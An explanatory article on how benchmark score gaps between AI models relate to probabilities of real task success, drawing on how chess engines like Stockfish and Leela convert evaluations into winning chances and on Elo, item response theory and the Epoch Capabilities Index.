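# Translating benchmark score gaps into probabilities of real-world task success

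## What a benchmark score measures and what a probability claim needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, with rules for running a model on them and a procedure, the grader, that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The benchmark score is the share of tasks that the grader marks as successes. If one model scores 70% and another 76%, the score gap is six percentage points. Developers publish scores with nearly every new model, and readers want to know what a six-point gap means for their own work. Chess engines convert the score of a position into a chance of winning, using curves that programmers fitted to finished games. Whether a similar conversion works for AI depends first on what a benchmark score measures.

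SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects on GitHub. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a change. The grader then applies the change and runs the project's tests. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 tasks in video-game programming, is stricter. Its grader adds hidden tests only after the model has finished, compiles everything together, and for many tasks starts a live game session with a server and several players. A task counts as a success only if the code compiles and every test passes. On one task, five of the eleven model set-ups passed nine of the ten tests and received no credit.

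Most people who compare benchmark scores want to know how likely a model is to succeed at real work, but they have only a score gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that readers use SWE-bench rankings to choose and buy systems. A buyer wants to know how many more jobs the better model would finish, and whether that is worth its price. A forecaster wants to know when models will manage a given kind of work. A safety evaluator who sees a higher score on hacking tasks has to judge how much more likely a real attack has become.

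### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Models behave partly at random, so the same model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore assign each task its own success probability for a given model, fixed set-up and grader. The benchmark score estimates the average of these probabilities. An average of 70% could come from a model that succeeds seven times in ten on every task, or from one that always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest.

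A benchmark score gives a model's average chance of success on the tasks in the test set. The gap between two models' scores gives the average change in that chance, which is six percentage points for the pair at 70% and 76%. But people who ask how much better a model is often want to know the chance that it succeeds on a task where the other one fails, as when their current model has just failed on a job. The two scores do not determine that chance.

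Suppose each model attempts every task once. The 76% model may solve everything that the 70% model solves, plus another 6% of the tasks. At the other extreme, it may solve all of the 30% of tasks that the weaker model fails, but fail on 24% that the weaker model solves. Both cases produce the same two scores, as does any amount of overlap in between, including the case in which the successes are statistically independent.

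| Share of tasks (%) | Both succeed | Only the 76% model | Only the 70% model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 70 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Independent successes | 53.2 | 22.8 | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Least overlap | 46 | 30 | 24 | 0 |

For the person whose job failed, the chance that switching models helps is the "only the 76% model" share divided by 30%, which is 20% in the top row and 100% in the bottom row.

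Only task-by-task results can narrow this down, and in the published ones, real pairs of models lie nearer the top row. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 successive programming requests each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.8% of the chains on its first attempt and the older Claude Opus 5 completed 60.7%, a gap of 6.1 points. Opus 5.5 alone completed 38 chains and Opus 5 alone completed 21, so the newer model succeeded on about 35% of the 110 chains where the older one failed. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are also 6.1 points apart, but their split is 46 chains to 29. Two other models tied at 143 chains, and each completed 41 that the other did not. Some of these differences are luck, since two runs of a single model would also differ.

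On SWE-bench Verified, the overlap is larger still. The two leading entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues counted only 36 tasks that just one of them solved. Among systems near the top of that table, the stronger member of a typical pair solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved, compared with 91.3% in the band just below. If the models at 70% and 76% overlapped to that degree, the better one would solve roughly 11 or 12% of tasks that the other failed, and the other would solve 5 or 6% that the better one failed.

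*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, reporting that accurate models tend to agree in their errors more than weak ones do. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) appears to be an exception, because it found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy still gave different answers to 16 to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. Those figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they are upper limits on how often one model was right and the other wrong.

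### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Percentage points are an awkward unit for moving a difference from one task to another. Six points on top of 70% makes sense, while six points on top of 97% does not. The usual remedy is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 50% is odds of 1, 75% is odds of 3, and 90% is odds of 9. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, turns this into a scale that is symmetric around zero and has no top or bottom. To get back from log-odds x to a probability p, one uses the logistic curve:

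p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Log-odds of −1 correspond to a 27% probability of success, 0 to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. Above 0, each further step adds less to the probability because the remaining chance of failure is smaller.

A score of 70% has log-odds of 0.85 and a score of 76% has 1.15, so the gap is about 0.31. The estimates that follow all depend on the assumption that the better model has this same log-odds advantage on every task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of success on a task, the better model would have about 58%. A 10% chance would rise to 13%, and a 95% chance to a little over 96%. The same advantage therefore adds eight points on one task and just over one on another. Statistical models of ability rely on a curve like this, called a link function, to convert the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. The logistic curve is the most common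 choice.

Even under that assumption, 0.31 is correct only if all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose the weaker model succeeds 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 45% of the time on the other half, which again averages 70%. An advantage of 0.31 on every task would raise the average only to about 74.5%. Reaching 76% takes an advantage of about 0.42. Because difficulty varies on every serious benchmark, the log-odds gap between two averages understates the gap on individual tasks.

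### Calibration is more than getting the order right

A formula's probabilities can be wrong, so they need to be checked for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and the same holds for every other probability. A benchmark can rank models perfectly even if its scores are not calibrated. Suppose two models score 70% and 76% on a benchmark but succeed on 35% and 38% of a company's real jobs. The benchmark ranks them correctly, but its scores are twice their real success rates.

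The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures this kind of error. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a model chances of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% on four jobs, and the model succeeds on the first two and fails on the others. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the Brier score is 0.125. A rival who puts the jobs in the same order but halves every figure, to 45%, 40%, 30% and 15%, gets 0.194. Saying 50% every time would earn 0.25. (Four jobs are of course far too few to judge anyone by; the point is the arithmetic.)

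The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30.

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, though. For the model with a 95% chance on half the tasks and a 45% chance on the other half, a forecaster who says 70% for every task is perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.21, but gives no help in deciding which tasks to hand over. A forecaster who can tell the two halves apart gets a better score of 0.148. A benchmark score on its own is roughly like the 70% forecast. Up to sampling error, it is calibrated for a task drawn at random from the benchmark, run in the same way and marked by the same grader. Calibration anywhere else requires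 further evidence.

### What any conversion needs

A probability of success applies to a particular collection of tasks, so converting a benchmark score into one requires defining which tasks it covers. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% on another. If three quarters of the work is of the harder kind, the agent's overall chance of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. With an even mix, it would be 50%. If the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the buyer's, running the benchmark more times will not correct for the difference.

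The mix of tasks can even change which model is ahead. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two models that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a reasoning benchmark of 5,761 questions. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction about three objects. A benchmark's label also isn't enough to establish which work it resembles. Across 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that model rankings agreed as closely between benchmarks labeled as testing different abilities as between those labeled as testing the same ability.

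The standard of success has to be explicit too, because both the level of a score and the size of a gap depend on it. The eleven set-ups in *GameEngineBench* passed 23.5% of their attempts. Without the tests that play through a live session, the same code would have passed 40.7% of the time, and the lead of Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have shrunk from about 14.5 points to 11. Which standard is right depends on the use. A studio that ships multiplayer games should want the strict one, though even that doesn't cover slow networks or heavy load.

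A probability claim also needs observed outcomes to fit the curve against, and this is where AI is worst off compared with chess. Chess programmers have millions of finished games. The matching data for a benchmark would be the results of real jobs done by models with known scores. Such data would show whether the benchmark has what testing specialists call predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Without results from real jobs, one can still fit a logistic curve to benchmark data, but the resulting probabilities are about benchmark tasks.

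Last, the model has to be used under the same conditions as in the test. A model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and controls what it sees and how often it can retry. Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the SWE-bench table with nine scaffolds, and its results went from 168 to 317 of 500 tasks solved, a range of almost 30 points. Different teams made those entries at different times, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole range. Cuadron and Gupta ran a more controlled comparison of four models under three alternative scaffolds on the same 58 chains, and scores fell by zero to 29 points. A six-point gap between models is small compared with these differences. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that the prompt and the amount of computing affect scores, and that test settings often differ from those of real products.

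### The chain from score to result

Getting from a benchmark score to a useful result takes several separate conversions, each with its own assumptions and data. A good fit at one conversion is not evidence for the next one.

1. From score to ability: a statistical model replaces the raw percentage with a position on a scale, so that results from easy and hard benchmarks become comparable. Scores close to 0 or 100% cause trouble here.
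2. From ability to success on one test task: the chance depends on how hard the task is, for which the time a skilled person needs is a common stand-in.
3. From one success to repeated success: a business that runs the same task every day needs the chance that all of the attempts succeed, not the average.
4. From passing the grader to doing the job: a colleague or a client may reject work that every automatic test accepts, and real jobs come with vaguer instructions than test tasks.
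5. From finished jobs to results in use: time saved, correct decisions or money earned, all of which also depend on the people who check the work and act on it.

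## How chess engines convert centipawns into winning chances

A chess engine is a program that analyzes positions and chooses moves. It searches millions of possible move sequences and evaluates the positions it reaches. An evaluation is a number for how much better one side stands. Its traditional unit is the centipawn, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines as one hundredth of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 centipawns, which most programs display as +1.00, used to mean an advantage of about one pawn.

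Chess players have long given the other pieces fixed values too. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) gives the values he learned as a beginner: three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Older engines started from values like these and adjusted them for factors such as an exposed king or badly placed pawns. Pav also used logistic regression on human games from Lichess, a free chess site, to estimate how much each extra piece adds to the log-odds of winning. Relative to a pawn, the estimated values were fairly close to the traditional ones, with bishops slightly above knights.

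Pawns are still a poor unit for predicting how a game will end, because the effect of falling one more pawn behind depends on how far behind a side already is. According to *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, by the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a side that is one pawn down can usually hold the position, a side that is two down has mostly lost, and going from ten down to eleven makes no difference.

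Neural networks then weakened the link between centipawns and the value of a pawn. Stockfish, the open-source engine that wins most computer championships, adopted a small neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions, and version 16.1 later dropped the last of the handwritten evaluation rules. The network computes its number from the placement of the pieces and has no setting for what a pawn is worth, so the scale can shift whenever the developers train a new one. VandeVondele (2022) reported in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, a note on a change to the program, that the evaluation Stockfish needed for a 50% chance of beating itself rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022.

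### Stockfish's win-draw-loss model

VandeVondele could measure that drift because Stockfish already had a formula for turning evaluations into chances of a win, a draw and a loss. He had added it two years earlier (VandeVondele, 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*), fitting it to a few million games.

The games come from Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers on which Stockfish plays itself to test proposed changes. Each side gets 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (Nurnberg, 2026) documents the latest fit, which used 2,046,412 games, all between versions of nearly equal strength, from ten days in August 2026. The games start from a collection of lopsided openings because top engines draw almost every game from balanced ones, which would leave few wins to learn from.

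A script then counts how many positions in the games had each combination of result, move number, remaining material and evaluation. In an example from Stockfish's instructions for the script, 668,132 positions from drawn games were at move 1, with all the pieces on the board and an evaluation of 35. The August games supplied about 109 million positions, half of them from drawn games.

To these counts the developers fit a logistic curve. If v is the evaluation in the engine's internal units, the chance of winning is

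W(v) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

The log-odds of a win are therefore (v − a)/b. The parameter a is the evaluation at which the engine wins half its games. The parameter b sets how gradual the curve is: each additional b units of evaluation raise the log-odds by 1. The chance of losing is the opponent's chance of winning, so it follows from the same formula with the sign of the evaluation reversed. Draws get whatever is left:

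L(v) = 1 / (1 + e^((a + v)/b))

D(v) = 1 − W(v) − L(v)

The same advantage is worth more early in a game than late, so a and b can't be constants. VandeVondele's first version made them depend on the move number. That was a stand-in for the phase of the game, and it causes trouble when somebody sets up a position from the middle of a game without a move count. The current version uses material, which *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains as the total value of both sides' pieces on the traditional scale. A full board counts 78. With m as the material divided by 58, the September 2026 fit is

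a = −142.721m³ + 372.352m² − 340.711m + 415.235

b = 5.938m³ + 15.613m² − 30.578m + 69.639

When 58 points of material remain, for instance after each side has lost a queen and a pawn, a is about 304 and b about 61, so an internal evaluation of 304 means a 50% chance of winning. The same evaluation means a chance of about 57% on a full board and about 37% when each side has only a rook and five pawns left.

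The formula fits the data well but not exactly. VandeVondele reported a close match mainly where the chance of winning is between 5 and 95%. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* describes a later fit that left out positions with fewer than 17 points of material, because including them made the curve less accurate for positions with more material.

In November 2022, VandeVondele used the model to redefine the centipawn. Stockfish now displays 100 × v/a, so an evaluation of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, regardless of the network's internal scale. The Stockfish team announced the convention with version 15.1. Lc0 (2023), which adopted the same convention, notes that removing one of White's central pawns from the starting position still changes the evaluation by roughly 1.00 (100 centipawns).

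Developers have to repeat the rescaling as the engine changes. After they added a second network, evaluations drifted upward, and Nurnberg (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, raised the internal value of 100 centipawns from 328 to 345. By January 2026 it was 385, and the September fit lowered it to 304. Stockfish therefore displayed a position as +1.00 in September that it had displayed as about +0.78 in August, although it played the position the same way.

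Michel (2020), in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, explains that the winning percentage is the share of wins among all recorded positions with the same evaluation and phase of the game, the only two features the model uses. Users can easily mistake it for the chance of winning from the specific position on the board. Another participant in the discussion complained that Stockfish showed winning chances even when only the two kings were left, a position that nobody can win. This happened because Stockfish had won and lost many test games after an evaluation of 0.00 late in the game, and the model treated those positions and two bare kings alike.

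### Leela predicts the result directly

Leela doesn't need a separate curve because its network learns to estimate results directly from games the engine plays against itself. At first, the network estimated only the expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Its developers give an example with a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, which is an expected score of 55.7%.

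An even evaluation can describe either a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. Separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss distinguish the two. In one championship game that ended in a draw, Stockfish displayed 0.0 from move 22 onward, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances up to about move 50 and put the chance of a draw below one half.

Most chess software expects centipawns, however, so Leela has to convert its estimate back. According to *Winning Percentage to Centipawns*, it used this formula after a revision, where Q is the expected score rescaled to run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win:

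centipawns = 111.71 × tan(1.562 × Q)

An expected score of 75% makes Q equal to 0.5, and the formula gives 111 centipawns. The formula Leela used before the revision gives 284 centipawns for the same expected score. Leela's evaluation of the position is the same in both cases, and only the displayed centipawn value differs.

Leela's network learned from its own games, so its raw estimates apply to games between players like itself. The 2023 release lets users correct for this by entering the two players' Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from past results. Leela then adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss. For slower games, the developers suggest adding 50 Elo points for every doubling of thinking time. To make Leela's evaluations comparable with Stockfish's, the same release added a display on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of a White win.

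### One evaluation, several winning chances

Lichess uses Stockfish to analyze games between humans, and a curve based on Stockfish playing itself would badly misstate their chances. Lichess therefore applies its own formula:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

This is the ordinary logistic curve in another form, with each centipawn adding 0.00368208 to the log-odds. Despite its name, Win% is an expected score, since it gives 50% for an even position and does not account for draws separately. Lichess uses it to judge mistakes. A move that loses 300 centipawns in an even position lowers the expected score from 50% to 25%, while the same loss from +900 lowers it by only about six points.

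*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) describes the data used to fit the constant. The programmer who fitted it started with the more than 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022. He kept games in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes on the clock, and he dropped those that ended by timeout, by abandonment or very quickly. That left 75,000 data points. Lichess had previously used a curve drawn up by hand.

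With the September 2026 parameters, Stockfish playing itself from a position it evaluates at +100 would win 50% of games, draw almost all the rest, and lose about 1 in 23,000. Counting a draw as half a win, its expected score is 75%. Lichess's formula gives 59% for the same +100.

A blogger who analyzes grandmaster games suspected that the Lichess curve was too flat for players of that level. To test this for *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, he ran Stockfish on about 4,500 games from the previous two years, taken from top tournaments, large open events and the chess olympiad. He kept the games in which one player was rated above 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points, so that a difference in skill wouldn't distort the result. On average, the grandmasters scored better from positions with a given evaluation than the Lichess formula predicts. The best-fitting logistic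 curve had a constant of 0.007545, about twice Lichess's, which gives an expected score of 68% at +100 centipawns.

| Evaluation (centipawns) | Stockfish against itself: win / draw / loss (%) | Stockfish expected score (%) | Lichess curve (%) | Logistic curve for grandmasters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 / 98.7 / 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 7.5 / 92.4 / 0.1 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| 100 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 75 | 59 | 68 |
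| 150 | 92.5 / 7.5 / 0 | 96 | 63 | 76 |
| 300 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 | 75 | 91 |

The curves differ in shape as well as steepness, so no single correction factor would convert one column into another. With a half-pawn advantage, Stockfish scores slightly less than the humans do, because its opponent defends so well that the game is nearly always drawn. At +150 centipawns, Stockfish almost always wins, while a strong human on Lichess still scores less than two thirds of the points.

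Even the better curve for grandmasters overestimated their scores from +300 upward, since people sometimes throw away winning positions. The blogger replaced it with an arctangent curve, which approaches 100% more slowly. It fitted large advantages better, though its predictions there were slightly too low. He chose and tested both curves on the same games, so the study is stronger evidence that the Lichess curve is too flat than that the arctangent curve is the right replacement.

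He attributes the steeper curve to stronger players, but part of the difference may come from the unit. Lichess's constant is based on games from June 2022, before Stockfish redefined the centipawn, and Lichess still lists that constant while using the latest Stockfish for its analysis. By VandeVondele's figures, a position that Stockfish now scores at +100 would have scored between +134 and +167 in the spring and summer of 2022. Lichess's curve gives 62 to 65% for those values, compared with 59% for +100. If the grandmaster study used a Stockfish version from after the change, as seems likely, the new unit alone would raise Lichess's constant to between about 0.0049 and 0.0061, closing a good part of the gap to 0.0075.

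### Whose games, at what speed, with which engine

The same number of centipawns can therefore mean quite different chances of winning, depending on where the fitted games came from. Much larger collections of human games show that these chances also depend strongly on the players' skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) counted wins directly instead of using a formula. It rounded evaluations to the nearest ten centipawns and counted how often players at different ratings won from each value, with at least 100,000 positions for every data point.

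Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops statistical tests for cheating in chess, has fitted logistic curves to human games at many rating levels. In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016), he reported a nearly perfect fit on more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000, who scored close to 70% from positions evaluated at +1.00. But the slope of the curve differs by rating level, as he explained in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018). An extra pawn matters little to a beginner but was close to decisive for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Regan asks "whose win expectation will you use?" in his lecture notes, *Value and Points Expectation* (2025).

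The speed of play matters too. Stockfish's user guide says that draws are less common in very fast games and that even a negative evaluation can end in a win against a weak opponent. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, by the blogger behind the grandmaster study, says that an expected score always has to refer to a particular pool of players and a time control.

The remaining problem is the engine, which Regan found harder to deal with than he had expected. He wanted to convert the evaluations of one engine, Komodo 10, into those of another, Stockfish 7. For players rated 2000, multiplying Komodo's evaluations by 1.046 made the two engines' curves agree. At other rating levels, the ratio between the curves' slopes varied from 0.96 to 1.06 with no clear pattern, even though each curve fitted very well individually. He gave up on a common conversion and concluded that he would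 have to refit his statistical model for each major release of each engine, with each set of training data taking a quarter of a million processor-hours.

Regan also pointed out why strong play does not guarantee meaningful evaluations. An engine chooses the move with the highest evaluation, so only the order of the moves matters. Its programmers can double every evaluation or compress the large ones, and it will choose the same moves as long as the order stays the same. The September 2026 update to Stockfish, for example, changed only the displayed evaluations and chances. Houdini, a commercial engine, was advertised as having "calibrated" evaluations, but Regan found that they disagreed with his data on slower games at every rating level. An engine's tournament victories are evidence that it ranks moves well, but they don't establish that the side it rates at +1.00 wins half the time.

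### Why the conversion works in chess

Despite these qualifications, the conversion in chess is still very good because of some unusual conditions. The most basic is that the rules and the goal are the same in a Fishtest game and in the game a user analyzes, so past positions are at least the right kind of evidence. A programming benchmark has different rules and goals from a company's own programming work.

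Everyone also agrees on whether a chess game was won, drawn or lost, whereas people may disagree about whether a report or a piece of software did the job at all. The chess training data are slightly less clean. In the 2020 discussion of Stockfish's model, a participant noted that Fishtest stopped games once the evaluation had stayed at 400 centipawns for a few moves and counted them as wins, although a few would have ended in draws. The Lichess programmer threw out games that players lost on time, where the result was clear but had little to do with the position.

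Engine developers also have a very large number of results. Ten days of testing gave Stockfish's developers two million games, and the script that fits the curve ran in 31 seconds. The 109 million positions provide less information than their number suggests, because all the positions from one game share its result. Regan notes the same weakness in his own data. Still, two million independent outcomes are enough to fit separate curves for different amounts of material and to refit them whenever the engine changes. AI developers also replace their models every few months, which makes the shortage of results from real jobs more serious.

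A centipawn evaluation also applies to a single position and is recalculated after every move, whereas a benchmark score averages a model's results over many tasks. That makes the score closer to a player's Elo rating, and it can't be converted into a chance of success on a particular task without some measure of how hard that task is.

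## Placing models and benchmarks on one ability scale

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how a game between them will go. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed the system for chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score 64%, and leads of 200 and 400 points raise that to 76% and 91%. Only the difference counts, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change the predictions. After a game, a player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the opponent loses some.

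The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published an equivalent formula in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability

P = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Setting strength s = 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, turns this formula into Elo's, so each additional 400 rating points multiply the odds of winning by ten. This is again the logistic curve, with each Elo point adding about 0.0058 to the log-odds.

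### What a preference rating predicts

The competitors can also be AI models. On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called LMArena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the strengths as ratings on an Elo-like scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a narrower test in which human graders rate interactive 3D scenes that models build. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives ratings on this test of 1318 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2. If those ratings follow the usual Elo convention, graders would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's in about 57% of comparisons.

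This is the probability of winning a vote, not of completing the task. Suppose graders care only whether a scene works, and toss a coin when both work or both fail. Astra's share of the votes would then be 50% plus half the difference between the two models' success rates, so 57% would imply a difference of about 13 percentage points. The models might succeed 98% and 85% of the time, or 15% and 2%. The rating gap would be the same in both cases, but people would want to use the scenes only in the first.

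Real voters also respond to looks, tone and length. Even if both models built a working scene every time, one could still win 57% of the votes because its scenes were prettier. A forecast of preferences may be just what someone choosing a chatbot needs. But a vote between two answers doesn't measure how well either model does the task, which someone who needs a job done has to know.

### Benchmark questions as opponents

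The same mathematics can measure models against tasks if each task also has a rating. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares this to chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings as players do. A player who solves a puzzle has in effect beaten an opponent with the same rating as the puzzle.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, works this way. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

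P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Apart from the units, this is Elo's formula with the question in the opponent's place. Each extra unit of ability, about 174 Elo points, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every question, hard or easy. The earlier example of models scoring 70% and 76% also assumed that the better model had the same log-odds advantage on every task.

Real questions differ in how well they separate strong from weak test-takers. A badly worded question may trip up good and bad models about equally, while a question that depends on one particular skill may split them cleanly. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope as well:

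P(correct) = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic curve. The extra realism means that a one-unit increase in ability no longer multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The factor is 2.7 where the slope is 1 and 7.4 where the slope is 2.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To use either model, one needs to know which questions each AI model got right, and many developers publish only the total. Epoch AI's researchers, working with colleagues at Google DeepMind on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were one big question. Their equation is

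score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a single difficulty value and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. The slope is shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and very hard tasks.

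Because the equation links models through benchmarks, it can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A's ability is then one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. If model B was tested only on the easy benchmark and model C only on the hard one, and each scored 50%, then C's ability must be two units higher than B's. The equation also predicts that C would score 88% on the easy benchmark and B would score 12% on the hard one.

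In the real table, 179 models and 38 benchmarks make 6,802 possible combinations, of which only 1,324, about a fifth, have scores. The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since those do little to connect the rest. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces all the scores exactly, so a program searches for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. It has 253 unknowns to estimate, with only about five scores per unknown.

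The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart in the original fit, so one unit is roughly 24 index points.

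### From a score gap to an ability gap

With a slope and a starting score, one can calculate what an extra unit of capability does:

| Score before (%) | After one more unit, slope 0.5 (%) | Slope 1 (%) | Slope 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 23 | 45 |
| 50 | 62 | 73 | 88 |
| 70 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |

At slope 1, one more unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the scale, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. The ability gap between two models is the difference in their log-odds, divided by the slope. The gap between 70% and 76% is 0.31 units at slope 1 and half that at slope 2. The gap between 90% and 96% is 0.98 units at slope 1, more than three times as much, so a small error in a score changes the estimated ability far more near the top.

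The predicted score is still an average over the benchmark's tasks, because a single difficulty value for the whole benchmark doesn't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

Individual models' scores can also be far from the averages predicted by their index values. Epoch AI published the scores behind its curves for three mathematics benchmarks. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school competition, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 73% of the problems, while Claude Opus 4.1, run without extended thinking, solved 40%, although their index values were only 0.02 points apart. On FrontierMath, a much harder set, GPT-5 mini scored 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10%, although Gemini's index value was two points higher. Epoch AI draws 90% confidence bands around its curves but warns that they cover the expected score at a given index value, so individual models can fall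 outside them.

The fit is decent across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that predictions explain on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern that a single capability number can't represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests them on images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse.

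### What the current values look like

In the index data of September 1, 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Their intervals overlap almost entirely with Fable's, so we can't really tell from the index which of the four was best.

Newer models have since moved ahead. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. *The Epoch Brief*, an October newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), puts Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Such shifts are normal because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, and new results for some models can change the scores of others.

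A two-point lead, like Astra's over Fable 5.1 in Lee's figures, is less than two months of progress. The best index value has been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The effect of two points on a score depends on the benchmark. With WinoGrande's slope, they would lift a model from 50% to 52%. OTIS Mock AIME has a much steeper slope. GPT-4o scored 6% on it with an index value of 129, and GPT-5 scored 87% with 150. Based on those two models alone, two points would lift a score there from 50% to about 61%.

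The leading model can also differ by field. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for some fields, and Lee reports that Astra reached 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A company that wants software written should give more weight to the three-point deficit than to the two-point lead. Even a field's own index covers only benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

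### The order is firmer than the distances

A more basic objection, raised by one critic in 2026, is that indices like Epoch AI's put models in a believable order but don't establish how far apart they are. If one model beats another on most benchmarks, almost any reasonable method will rank it higher. But whether one gap between models is twice as large as another depends on the link function, which the index's builders choose.

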